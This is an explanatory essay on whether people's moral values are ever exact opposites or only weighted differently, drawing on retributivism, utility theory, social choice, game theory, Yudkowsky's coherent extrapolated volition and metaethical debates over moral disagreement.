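# Are people's moral values ever exact opposites, or only weighted differently?

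## The question and the ideas it needs

People disagree about punishment, abortion, religion, the treatment of animals and much else. In any of these disagreements, two people may want opposite things, so that whatever pleases one displeases the other. Or they may want much the same things but differ over how much of one they would give up to get more of another. The two cases can look alike from the outside. But when both people have to live under a single decision, they can often find a deal if they share values and only weight them differently, whereas they have much less to trade if they want opposite things.

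Is a murderer's suffering in prison good in itself, apart from whether prison stops him from killing again or deters others? Retributivists hold that people who commit serious wrongs deserve proportionate punishment, and that giving it to them is right or good even if it has no further benefit. The most prominent modern defender of this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) is the legal philosopher Michael Moore, for whom "the guilty receiving their just deserts is an intrinsic good". The philosopher T. M. Scanlon finds it "morally repugnant" to think that human suffering could ever be good in itself. Victor Tadros, another critic, calls retributivism "barbaric".

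A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy isolates the point. A judge must sentence a man for rape. An illness has since left the man unable to commit violent crimes, and he has enough money not to need to commit other kinds. The judge could send him to enjoy himself on a tropical island, provided that he regularly reported to a prison there and posed for the cameras in prison clothes. The public would believe he was suffering, so the film would deter others, and nobody would ever find out. Many people still think this sentence unjust. The need to prevent crime cannot explain their unease, because the trick would prevent as much crime as a real sentence. Some of it may come from the lie to the public, but the rest seems to come from the thought that he deserves worse.

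On one reading, the two sides' values are directly opposed. The retributivist wants the murderer to suffer and the critic wants him not to, each for no further reason.

On the other reading, both sides care about desert and mercy but weigh them differently. Moore insists that retributivists are "not monomaniacal". He says that other goods can outweigh the good of punishing a minor wrong, and that the drawbacks of punishment count against it. Dahan Katz (2023), in *The Dogma of Opposing Welfare and Retribution*, argues that a person can support retribution and also care about human welfare. She suggests, without claiming to prove it, that both may come from respect for the equal worth of persons, which gives someone reason to protect people's welfare before an attack and to respond to the attack afterwards. She adds that most retributivists do not regard suffering as good in itself, and that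 some hold only that punishing the guilty is a duty.

Neither reading fits everybody. If one person counts the murderer's pain as a small good and another counts it as an evil, no adjustment of weights will make them agree on that point. But a person who denies that the pain is good may be indifferent to it rather than want the opposite. Even when people do want opposite things for the murderer, their disagreement is narrower than "exact opposites" suggests, because they still want the same thing for his victim. Dahan Katz points out that a retributivist detests the original crime as much as her critics do.

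### Values, rankings and utilities

A person's *value system* is everything they care about for its own sake, and how much they care about each thing. These things are their *terminal values*. Philosophers also speak of intrinsic value, as the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* notes. An *instrumental value* is something a person wants only because it leads to something else. Money is an instrumental value for most people.

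Confusing the two makes people look more opposed than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the death penalty as an example of a dispute that can rest on opposing beliefs about effects. Suppose one voter supports executions because she thinks they deter murder, and another opposes them because he thinks they don't. They want opposite laws but may share a terminal value, fewer murders. Evidence about deterrence could in principle resolve their disagreement, but it wouldn't resolve one about whether the murderer's pain is good in itself.

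To compare two value systems precisely, we need a way to write down what a person prefers. The simplest is a *preference ranking*, a list of options from most to least preferred. For example, a judge named Anna might rank three possible outcomes in the murder case, with twenty years in prison first, five years second, and the comfortable island last.

A person's ranking of outcomes doesn't show how strongly she prefers one to the next. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Her choices show the order of her preferences, but not whether she wants tea twice as much as coffee. Early in the twentieth century, this problem led economists such as Vilfredo Pareto to doubt that numerical measures of preference made sense at all.

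Gambles get round the problem. A gamble, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a lottery that assigns a probability to each of several outcomes. Offer Anna a choice between five years for certain and a retrial that will end either in twenty years or on the island. If the harsh verdict is almost sure, she will want the retrial. If it is very unlikely, she will settle for the five years. Somewhere in between lies a probability at which she does not mind which she gets. Say it is 70%. Now give twenty years the number 1, the island 0 and five years 0.7. These numbers are Anna's *utility function*, and they predict her choices among gambles through a formula that EconPort, a university's online economics handbook, writes as

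u(g) = p₁u(a₁) + p₂u(a₂) + … + pₙu(aₙ)

Here g is the gamble, the a's are its outcomes and the p's are their probabilities. A retrial with a 60% chance of twenty years comes to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is less than 0.7, so Anna takes the five years. At 80% she takes the retrial. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of consistency conditions has a utility function of this kind. Real people do not always satisfy these conditions, so a utility function is an idealised description of a person.

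Suppose a colleague, Ben, ranks the three outcomes exactly as Anna does but is indifferent at 30%, which puts five years at 0.3. If the retrial carries a 60% chance of a long sentence, Ben takes it and Anna refuses. Comparing only their rankings would not reveal this difference, which arises because five years lies most of the way up from Anna's worst outcome to her best, but less than a third of the way up from Ben's worst to his best.

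The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. Doubling all of Anna's numbers, or adding ten to each, would not change any choice they predict. So the 0 for the island does not mean that Anna thinks it is worthless, and comparing her 0.7 with Ben's 0.3 does not show which of them cares more about the case.

### Choosing for a group

Suppose a third judge, Carla, ranks the outcomes in the opposite order, with the island first and twenty years last, and the three judges must agree on one sentence. They need an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one ranking or choice. Social choice theory is the study of such procedures. List (2013), in *Social choice theory*, includes votes, preferences, judgments and welfare among the things that groups combine.

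Different rules give different results. A majority vote gives the murderer twenty years, because Anna and Ben both put that first. A rule that adds up utilities gives no answer until somebody decides how to put three people's numbers on one scale. If every judge has a veto, the judges reach no decision.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that at least one person prefers and nobody disprefers, so it avoids the quarrel over rules. Raising the sentence from five years to twenty is not a Pareto improvement, because Carla objects. But if all three judges want fewer murders, a prison course that makes the man less likely to kill again, without worsening anything else they care about, would be one. Anna and Carla can therefore both gain from a change even though they rank the sentences in exactly opposite orders. If they shared no preferences at all, including the wish for fewer murders, no Pareto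 improvement between them would be possible.

People who weight the same values differently have far more room to compromise than people whose values are opposites. If Anna cares mostly about how courts punish murder and Carla mostly about how they punish theft, each can concede on the issue she cares about less.

### Extrapolated volition

The discussion so far has used the judges' preferences as they are today. But people want some things only because they are misinformed, so a procedure that gave everyone what they asked for would often disappoint them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky used *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asks for box A.

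An *extrapolated volition* is what a person or group would want with more knowledge, better reasoning and more self-understanding. The simplest case is more knowledge. In an example from the forum LessWrong, someone asks a friend for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. The friend brings lemonade, guessing that the person would want it if they knew there was no juice. Better reasoning can change what someone wants more deeply. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies over time. Self-understanding may make the deepest changes. Yudkowsky imagined that Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred's real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing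 as part of what Fred really wants.

Moral philosophers had already worked with similar ideas. LessWrong lists the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman as one of the closest. To reach it, a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. LessWrong also lists the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which look to the advice a better-informed version of a person would give.

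Yudkowsky added a use for the idea in 2004. He worked at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and was asking what a machine far more capable than any human should try to do if its makers could give it any goal. He proposed that it should begin by acting on the *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". The machine would act only where those wishes agree. He included growing up together because people change their minds in company, and he did not want a forecast of what each would think alone.

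Yudkowsky had two reasons for not writing a list of good principles into the machine. First, human beings have hundreds of drives, and a machine that followed only ten principles would override whatever those ten left out. It might, for instance, keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Second, whoever wrote the list might be wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told such a machine to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky wanted a starting procedure that would discover such mistakes and could replace itself if people turned out to want something else. He treated the details as provisional. Within two days of writing the essay he called it obsolete, and he left open the possibility of scrapping the whole idea the following year.

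Arbital also gives a simple example of what agreement means here. Nearly everyone, however well informed, would want a machine not to turn them into paperclips, so the machine should prevent that. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so the machine should not interfere with that choice.

This proposal depends on how much people's informed wishes agree. If one person's wish is the exact reverse of another's, the two cancel and the machine has nothing to act on. Yudkowsky accepted this, and when asked how the procedure would force people's wishes to agree, he replied that it would not, and that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent. He was still hopeful, writing that Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other and such hatreds cancel out, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes add up. He supported this conjecture about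 people with a few examples and no measurements. By 2023 he also accepted that under some bargaining rules, a tiny minority who truly wanted the reverse of what others want could capture most of the outcome.

The same difficulty arises without a machine, for example when a parliament writes one sentencing law for a whole country or a family shares one house. Each can look for values its members share, but how much it finds depends on how much they agree. The first question is therefore whether a large population contains *strict negations*, pairs of people with exactly opposite preferences over all outcomes and all gambles among them. The second is what values a group can still hold in common if it does contain such pairs, and how much more it can hold in common if its members are opposed on some points and only weigh the rest differently.

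## Exact opposites, partial opposites and different weights

Carla, the judge who ranks the three sentences in the reverse of Anna's order, may not be Anna's exact opposite. Their rankings cover only sure outcomes, and the two judges may still agree about gambles.

Anna gave twenty years in prison the number 1, five years 0.7 and the island 0. Suppose Carla gives the island 1, five years 0.7 and twenty years 0, so that the two judges disagree about every pair of sentences. Both must choose between five years for certain and a retrial that is equally likely to end in twenty years or on the island. Each values the retrial at 0.5 and the five years at 0.7, so both choose the five years. They would both still choose the five years if the retrial's chance of ending in twenty years were anywhere between 30% and 70%.

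To oppose Anna over gambles as well, Carla would have to put five years at exactly 0.3. Anna is indifferent between five years and a retrial with a 70% chance of twenty years. If Carla preferred either of these, her exact opposite would have to prefer the other, and Anna doesn't. So Carla must be indifferent too, and to her that retrial is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The same reasoning fixes her number for every other sentence the judges might consider. In general, two people's values are strict negations of each other when their utility functions satisfy

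u₂ = −a·u₁ + b

where a is a positive number and b can be any number. (If Carla puts five years at 0.3, a and b are both 1.) The formula needs a and b because the scale and the zero of a utility function are arbitrary. A forum post, *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, points out that the payoffs of two exact opposites therefore need not add up to a constant, let alone to zero.

Most disagreements fall short of exact opposition. In a *partial inversion*, two people disagree about whether some things are good or bad but still rank some pairs of options the same way. Anna and the version of Carla who puts five years at 0.7 are an example. In a *difference of weight*, two people agree about which things are good and which are bad but would trade them off at different rates. For instance, two voters may both want fewer burglaries and less surveillance, but one would accept a camera on every street to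 prevent ten burglaries a year, while the other would accept it only to prevent a hundred.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa used the link between reversed preferences and reversed utilities in game theory in 1957, and Robert Aumann stated it in 1987. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) could find no proof for games in the literature and supplied two. A two-person game is *strictly competitive* if, whenever the players change their strategies, which may involve choosing moves at random, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Every such game is zero-sum once we rescale one player's utilities. This is harder to show than the point about Carla, because two players who randomise separately can produce only some of the possible gambles over outcomes.

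One of the proofs by Adler and colleagues rescales both players' payoffs to run from 0 to 1, flips one player's scale, and finds the outcome where the two tables of numbers differ most. It then mixes the first player's best and worst outcomes until she is indifferent between the mixture and that outcome. Her opponent must be indifferent too, so the tables must differ by the same amount for the mixture as for the outcome. But the tables have the same number for her best outcome, so the mixture's difference is an average that includes a zero. It can't equal the largest difference unless the largest difference is zero, which makes the tables identical. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extended the result to a much wider class of games, including games with infinitely many moves. They also warn that players who are opposed over definite moves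 may not be opposed once they can randomise, which is how the two versions of Carla differ.

### One shared preference is enough

Under this definition, if two people rank even one pair of outcomes the same way, or one pair of gambles with known odds, their values are not strict negations. The retributivist's and her critic's values are therefore not strict negations, because both people would prefer that the murderer had never killed anyone.

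Exact opposites must also be indifferent to the same things. Suppose a woman and a man are both entirely selfish. She doesn't care whether he eats tonight, but he cares a great deal, so they aren't exact opposites, even if they compete fiercely. If she were even slightly kind and would rather he ate than starved, he would have to want to starve to be her exact opposite.

The test works only for outcomes, or for gambles whose odds both people accept. Support for the same policy is not enough, because people may expect different outcomes from it. One voter may support executions because she thinks they deter murder, while another supports them because he wants more murders and thinks executions make a society more violent. The test also can only disprove that two people's values are exact opposites, because people who have ranked many pairs of options in opposite ways might still rank the next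 pair alike.

### The options on the table

People have opposite preferences over the options available to them far more often than over all possible outcomes. Two chess players, for example, want opposite results from their game, but neither wants the building to catch fire. When there are only two options, any two people who disagree rank them in exactly opposite order, whatever else they believe. The votes in a yes-or-no referendum therefore can't show whether voters on opposite sides have opposite values or share most of their values and weigh one of them differently.

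The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on nuclear deterrence, made the same point about war in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He called a situation pure conflict when the two sides' interests are completely opposed, and thought this would arise only in "a war of complete extermination, otherwise not even in war". Enemies who can still hurt each other usually both prefer a limited war to mutual destruction, so they have something to bargain about.

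Schelling showed the range of possibilities with a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains and can't communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they choose different stations and Moriarty wins it when they choose the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win whenever they choose the same station, it is pure coordination. In a third version, both win if they meet, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at another. Schelling called this a *mixed-motive* game and thought it was the most like real disputes. The Nobel committee's background paper for the 2005 economics prize, which he shared with Aumann, credits him with emphasising that almost all decisions involving several people mix common and conflicting interests.

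Schelling's cases are good evidence that pure conflict is rare between parties who want to survive, but weaker evidence about moral values. Two governments share an interest in avoiding nuclear war because each fears its own destruction. A government whose values were the exact opposite of the other's would welcome a war that destroyed them both, if the other preferred peace. Schelling didn't argue that nobody could have such values, and nothing in game theory rules them out.

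He insisted that we count every outcome the two sides could bring about, including through threats and bribes. If one chess player can pay the other to lose, the game is no longer pure conflict. The range of possible outcomes also matters when a group has to make decisions together. If a parliament votes yes or no on a single bill that touches none of its members' shared values, those values can't help it agree. They may help if it can amend the bill or vote on several bills at once.

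### When both sides gain from two disputes

Adding a second issue can help even when people disagree about that one too. Ann and Ben, two town councillors, are considering two measures. Measure X closes the shops on Sundays, and measure Y bans fur farms. Ann values X at 10 and Y at −2. Ben values X at −2 and Y at 10. Each councillor values the town as it is now at 0, and we can add a councillor's values for X and Y to get the value of both measures together.

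| What the council does | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0 | 0 |
| X only | 10 | −2 |
| Y only | −2 | 10 |
| Both measures | 8 | 8 |

Ann and Ben disagree on every issue. If the council votes on X alone, Ann is for it and Ben against, and if it votes on Y alone, they swap sides. But each gains 8 if the council passes X and Y together, so they both prefer that to doing nothing. Their values are therefore not exact opposites. We don't need to compare Ann's 8 with Ben's to show this, only each person's 8 with their own zero for doing nothing.

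Suppose the law forbade the council to pass both X and Y. Ann would then rank the remaining options X, neither, Y, and Ben would rank them in exactly the reverse order, as with Anna and Carla. But Ann and Ben would both prefer a coin toss between X and Y to passing neither, because the toss is worth 4 to each of them.

If outcomes are plotted with Ann's gain on one axis and Ben's on the other, a pure conflict that includes gambles has all its points on one straight line that slopes down. Ben loses 1 for every 5 that Ann gains on the line for measure X alone, and gains 5 for every 1 that she loses on the line for measure Y. Schelling's general rule, given in a footnote, is that two pure conflicts at the same time leave room for negotiation unless their lines have the same slope.

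Ben is Ann's strict negation only if his weights are hers with the signs reversed and the proportions unchanged. If Ann values X at 10 and Y at −2, Ben could value them at −10 and 2, or at −5 and 1. With −5 and 1, passing both measures would give Ann 8 and Ben −4, and no package or lottery could please them both. People who take opposite sides on every issue are therefore strict negations only if they also agree on how much each issue matters relative to the others.

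### Values as directions

The example extends to any number of issues. Let each thing that people care about be a dimension, and write a person's value system as a list of weights, positive for what she wants more of and negative for what she wants less of. We can draw this list as an arrow. The angle θ between two people's arrows v and w measures how opposed they are, and its cosine is

cos θ = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₚwₚ) / (|v| |w|)

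where p is the number of dimensions and |v| is the length of v. A cosine of 1 means that the two people have the same values, and −1 means strict negation. For Ann and Ben it is (−20 − 20) / 104, or about −0.38, which is an angle of about 113 degrees.

The angle also shows how often two people would disagree. If two options differ in a random direction, the chance that the two people rank them in opposite order is the angle divided by 180 degrees. Ann and Ben would disagree about 63% of such choices. Two people whose values are at a right angle would disagree about half of them.

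A difference in weights can be a bigger disagreement than a partial inversion. Two people with weights of 10 and 1 and of 1 and 10 want all the same things, but their weight vectors are 79 degrees apart. Two people with weights of 10, 10 and 1 and of 10, 10 and −1 want opposite things on the third issue, but their vectors are only 8 degrees apart. The angle can never exceed 90 degrees if two people want the same things on every issue, but it can be almost anything up to 180 degrees if they want opposite things on some issues.

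In a group of three or more, people can't all be exact opposites of one another. If two people are both exact opposites of Ann, they have the same values as each other. More generally, the average cosine between pairs in a group of n people can't fall below −1/(n − 1), because the squared length of the sum of their arrows (each scaled to length 1) can't be negative. The limit is −0.5 for three people and close to zero for a large population. So if a large share of the pairs in a large population are strongly opposed, other pairs must agree enough to roughly offset them.

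How many near-opposites should we expect? If people's arrows pointed in random directions, geometry would give the answer. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the probability density of the angle between two random arrows in p dimensions as

h(θ) = [Γ(p/2) / (√π · Γ((p − 1)/2))] · (sin θ)ᵖ⁻²

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. As p grows, the sine term concentrates the angles around 90 degrees, so most pairs are neither allies nor enemies. Call two people near-opposites if their cosine is below −0.9, which means an angle of more than 154 degrees. They would still rank up to one random pair of options in seven the same way. Adding up the density beyond that angle gives the following chances.

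| Independent dimensions | Chance that a random pair are near-opposites | Near-opposites of one person among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 in 100 | 400 million |
| 10 | 8 in 100,000 | 640,000 |
| 20 | 1.4 in 100 million | about 110 |
| 50 | about 1 in 10¹⁹ | almost certainly none |

Eight billion people form about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs. With ten dimensions, about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ of those pairs would be near-opposites, and with fifty dimensions, about four would be.

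Exact negation has probability zero in this model, however many people there are, because the proportions between two people's weights would have to match perfectly. But Cai and colleagues' formula for the largest angle between any two people implies that, with ten dimensions and eight billion people, the most opposed pair would typically be about half a degree from exact opposition. The zero probability depends on letting weights take any value. If each person counted each of ten issues as +1 or −1, one pair in 1,024 would be exact negations.

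Near-opposites can still find changes that suit them both, but they gain little from them. If the cosine between two people's values is −0.9, then among changes of the same size, the one that helps both equally gives each about 22% of what they would get from the change they like best. For the most opposed pair among eight billion people, that falls to about 0.4%. Such a pair is half a degree from being exact opposites, but that difference would hardly matter to anyone trying to find them a compromise.

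All of this is an illustration that assumes people's values point in random directions, which nobody's do. If everyone also gave the same weight to one further thing, such as the survival of humanity, and that weight were only a quarter as long as the rest of their arrow, the lowest possible cosine would be −0.88 and there would be no near-opposites.

A single overriding cause would make near-opposites common. If half the population wanted above all for a certain religion to prevail and the other half wanted above all for it to disappear, nearly half of all pairs would be near-opposites, no matter how many lesser issues they agreed on. The effect is similar when people's views on different issues go together. If a person's view on one of ten questions predicts their views on the other nine, the ten questions form only one dimension. Surveys can show which of these cases is closest to actual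 people.

### Values that allow no trade

When we represent a person's values as utilities or arrows, we assume that she would give up some of one value for enough of another. Some people deny this about their deepest values. A person has a *lexical* ordering of two values if even the smallest amount of the first matters more to her than any amount of the second. *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values* (Boot 2020) gives the example of John Rawls's theory of justice, which puts basic liberties ahead of equal opportunity, and equal opportunity ahead of his principle for distributing income. Psychologists speak of *sacred values* when people refuse to trade something, such as a holy site or a human life, for money or other ordinary goods.

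Someone with an absolute priority has no utility function of the kind we gave Anna. Suppose that Dora puts liberty first and wealth second. She likes being free and rich best, being free and poor next, and being unfree and rich least. If she can either be free and poor for certain or gamble between the other two outcomes, she refuses any gamble that carries a chance of losing her liberty, even one in a billion, and takes it only if there is no such chance. No probability makes her indifferent, so we can't give the middle outcome a number. The proofs about reversed utilities require that there always be such a probability. We can still ask whether another person has the reverse of Dora's preferences, but we can't use the formula or the angle to answer.

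Absolute priorities leave less room for deals between people who want the same things. Suppose Emil also values liberty and wealth but puts wealth first. A reform would increase liberty by 2 units and reduce wealth by half a unit. If Dora weighted liberty three times as heavily as wealth and Emil did the reverse, both would accept the reform, though Emil only by a small margin. With absolute priorities, Emil refuses because he won't give up any wealth for liberty. The two can still agree on a reform that increases both liberty and wealth.

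Putting one value above everything else causes much more conflict when people want opposite things. Two voters might both put abortion first, with one wanting the law to ban it and the other wanting the law to protect it. Both also want fewer road deaths. By the common-ranking test, their values are not strict negations, since both would choose the party with safer roads if the parties had the same abortion policy. But if the parties differ even slightly on abortion, road deaths won't affect either vote, and the two will be on opposite sides in every such election. Opposite views on a single value can therefore divide two people on almost every choice they face, even if they agree about everything else.

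Perhaps few people really have such priorities. Boot cites the philosopher John Broome, who thinks "it is implausible that any value lexically dominates any other". People's behaviour often supports him. Someone who put human life absolutely above convenience could never drive to a shop, because every trip carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. But people may hold a limited version of such a priority. In Boot's account of Rawls, for example, liberty takes priority over economic growth only above a minimum level of welfare. A very large finite weight also produces the same choices as an absolute priority in most everyday situations. If abortion mattered a million times more than road safety to the voters above, they would behave much as they do now, and we could treat abortion as an overriding cause in the model of arrows.

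Boot thinks the more common obstacle is that some values can't be traded off at an exact rate. He compares an egalitarian policy with a welfare policy that is less fair but makes people richer. Suppose neither seems better. If they were equally good, a second welfare policy that made people noticeably richer than the first one did would have to be better than the egalitarian policy. Boot finds this implausible, so he concludes that the original two policies were not equally good, or even roughly so. He thinks such gaps can be wide, so that equally reasonable people can settle on very different weights.

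His argument depends on the judgement that the richer policy is still not better than the other. A critic could reply that one policy is better and we can't tell which. But if Boot is right, some people have no definite preference over a range of trade-offs, and we would have to draw their values as a spread of arrows. Such a person's exact opposite would have to be undecided about exactly the same choices.

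## What a moral disagreement can be about

Two nurses are looking after a child with flu and a high temperature. One says it would be wrong to give him aspirin, and the other says it wouldn't. They contradict each other, but both want only for the boy to get well. The first nurse knows that aspirin can, in rare cases, cause dangerous swelling of the brain in children with viral infections, and the disagreement ends when she tells her colleague this.

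People can also want opposite things without contradicting each other. Immanuel Kant retold a joke about Francis I of France, who declared that he wanted just what his brother Charles wanted. Charles V, the Holy Roman Emperor, wanted Milan. They went to war over the city, although each man's statement about what he wanted was true.

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People *disagree in belief* when they hold beliefs that can't both be true. They *disagree in attitude* when one is for something and the other is against it, and at least one of them has a reason to try to change the other's mind. In one of his examples, John wants to play football and his mother doesn't want him to. They agree about how dangerous it is, so they disagree only in attitude.

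Most moral disputes involve disagreement about both the facts and what each side wants. In a later paper, Stevenson described a union and a company arguing over whether the workers ought to be paid more. They argue about the cost of living and the company's earnings, but these matter only because they might change what each side wants. The dispute would end if both sides came to favour the same wage, even if they still disagreed about the cost of living, and it would continue if they agreed on every fact but still favoured different wages.

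People can disagree in attitude without having opposite terminal values. A union and a company could both care about the workers' families and still disagree about wages. The union may want higher wages so that the workers can feed their families, and the company may want lower wages so that it can stay open and keep employing them.

Philosophers also disagree about what conflicts in a moral dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. *Moral realists* think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so Jane and Eric hold conflicting beliefs about a single claim. *Relativists* think the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a person or group. On the crudest version, Jane is reporting that she disapproves of eating meat, and Eric is reporting that he doesn't. Both reports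 can be true, and critics object that Jane and Eric would then not be disagreeing at all. Some relativists reply that the two still have conflicting attitudes. *Expressivists*, including Stevenson, think a moral conviction is itself an attitude, such as a desire or a dislike, and that Jane and Eric disagree because their attitudes conflict.

We can ask whether Jane's and Eric's values are opposed without deciding which of them is right. A realist can say that one of them is mistaken, but they may still want opposite things. She can also say that Jane believes eating meat is wrong but doesn't care, in which case Jane and Eric disagree about whether it is wrong and may still want the same dinner.

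### "Not required" and "forbidden"

Suppose Jane thinks everyone is required to give to charity. Omar has no opinion. Eric thinks giving is not required. Greta thinks giving is forbidden, perhaps because she believes it degrades the people who receive it. None of these three agrees with Jane, but only Greta thinks people must not do what Jane thinks they must.

The difference between Eric and Greta is obvious in ordinary language, but expressivists have trouble explaining it. If they say that to think an act is required is to disapprove of not doing it, they can describe only three of the four people.

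| Person | What they think about giving | The attitude, according to the expressivist |
|---|---|---|
| Jane | It is required | Disapproves of not giving |
| Omar | No opinion | Doesn't disapprove of not giving |
| Eric | It is not required | ? |
| Greta | It is forbidden | Disapproves of giving |

The philosopher Nicholas Unwin pointed out this gap in 1999. If we negate Jane's disapproval of not giving, we get Omar's attitude. If we switch the object of her disapproval to giving, we get Greta's. Neither attitude fits Eric, because he has made up his mind, unlike Omar, and is happy for people to give, unlike Greta.

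The obvious repair is to add a second attitude, tolerance, and say that Eric tolerates not giving. Mark Schroeder, in *Being For* (2008), objected that this leaves the disagreement between Jane and Eric unexplained. Someone who intends to leave and also intends to stay is inconsistent because he has the same attitude to two things that can't both happen. But disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes to the same thing, and the expressivist has so far assumed that they conflict without explaining why.

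Schroeder's alternative was to give moral thoughts more structure, so that the four people hold four different positions. Jane is for blaming people who don't give, Omar isn't for blaming them, Eric is for not blaming them, and Greta is for blaming people who do give. Jane and Eric also conflict in the familiar way, because nobody could both blame and not blame the same people. But when Schroeder worked out what expressivists would have to say about the rest of language to keep this solution, he found those commitments so hard to accept that he thought expressivism was probably false.

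Realists don't have this problem, but the distinction matters to anyone who wants to measure how opposed people are. Eric might be indifferent to charity, or he might love it and give more than Jane does. He opposes blaming people who don't give. A survey that asked whether giving is required and treated every "no" as the reverse of "yes" would count both Eric and Greta as Jane's opposites.

### Taking a dispute apart

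Two sides in a moral disagreement can differ about the facts, about whose interests count, about how much weight to give the things they both care about, or about ends, the things they want for their own sake. To find out how deep a disagreement goes, we can take these in order and ask at each step whether the two sides would still disagree if they settled the earlier ones. The order is useful because people often mistake a disagreement about facts for one about ends.

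In his doctoral thesis *Moral Disagreement*, Peter Caven (2015) writes that some people think abortion is a form of murder and others think it is no worse than removing a tumour. Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as when a fetus can first feel pain, how many abortions a ban would prevent and how many women would be injured by illegal ones. Some religious people also believe that God gives an embryo a soul at conception, which is a factual claim too, even though no medical test could check it.

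Two people who agree about all of this may still differ on whether a ten-week fetus is already somebody who loses a life when it is aborted. They disagree about whose interests count, although they may have exactly the same view about killing people.

Agreement on that point wouldn't always end the dispute either. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson granted, for the sake of argument, that a fetus is a person from conception. She then asked readers to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought it would be permissible to disconnect him. A critic who disagrees may care about the same two things, the violinist's life and a person's control over her own body, but give more weight to his life.

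People might disagree about terminal ends, the things they value for their own sake. One person might value chastity this way and want the risk of pregnancy to discourage casual sex, while another might value sexual freedom. They would be opposed on that point even if they agreed on everything else. But the opposite of thinking that abortion is forbidden is thinking that it is required, and hardly anyone in the public debate thinks that. Most defenders of legal abortion, like Eric, want the woman to decide.

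Whether a voter supports foreign aid can depend on both the facts and the weight she gives foreigners. Suppose a million dollars does twenty times as much good abroad as it does at home. A voter who gives foreigners the same weight as her compatriots will support sending it. So will a voter who gives them a tenth of the weight, because 20 × 0.1 = 2, which is more than 1. A voter who gives them a fiftieth will not, because 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. If the money did only five times as much good abroad, the second voter would oppose sending it, even though her values hadn't changed.

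All three of these voters would rather foreigners did well than badly. A voter who gave foreigners no weight would be indifferent to how they did, and she would disagree with the three about whose interests count. A voter's goals would be opposed to the three voters' goals only if she counted a foreigner's gain as a loss.

The four questions overlap somewhat, since giving somebody no weight is much the same as not counting them. They still distinguish disagreements better than the word "fundamental", which people use for several of these differences. Caven calls a moral disagreement fundamental if two people in the same situation understand the non-moral facts in the same way and reason without error, but still reach different conclusions about what is best. He argues that such disagreements exist both between and within cultures, but thinks they come from giving different weights to a broadly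 similar range of values. Two people can therefore disagree fundamentally, in his sense, even if they value all the same things.

### Shared values behind opposed politics

In 2018 two bloggers argued about how much disagreement remains once the facts are settled. Ozy, who is on the left, thought conservatives had different goals, not just different means to the same ones, and would sacrifice justice, equality and happiness for things Ozy considered worthless or bad. By Ozy's values, about half the country was evil, and the sensible response was to shame those people out of their values and teach their children better ones.

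Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that Ozy was treating people as if each had a single consistent goal. He used foreign aid as an example. People who say all humans matter equally almost never propose taking money from health care for poor Americans to pay for clinics in Africa, where it would do more good. People who say a country should look after only its own citizens still gave money to Japan after the 2011 tsunami. Alexander suspected that nearly everyone feels some loyalty to people close to them and some sympathy for strangers, but plays down one of the two when stating a principle.

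He also pointed out that many Americans had changed their minds about immigration within about a decade, as their parties did. He took this to mean that they had always had instincts on both sides. The deepest difference he could find in his own life was with a former girlfriend, who shared nearly all his political opinions. She thought it was good to bring extra happy people into existence and he didn't, and they were no closer to agreeing after a dozen arguments.

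Alexander developed this into a theory in *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*. People need to discourage crime, but few can work out how much punishment would do it. They rely instead on anger at wrongdoers, which many turn into the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Some then value that suffering for its own sake. In a dialogue in the essay, one character calls this a misfiring of an obsolete instinct. The other replies that love of Yellowstone National Park is just as obsolete, since it probably comes from an instinct for finding places with food. Alexander adds that the wish to relieve suffering may have a similar origin. He concludes that people's values differ, but most of us have at least a trace of the instincts behind the values we reject.

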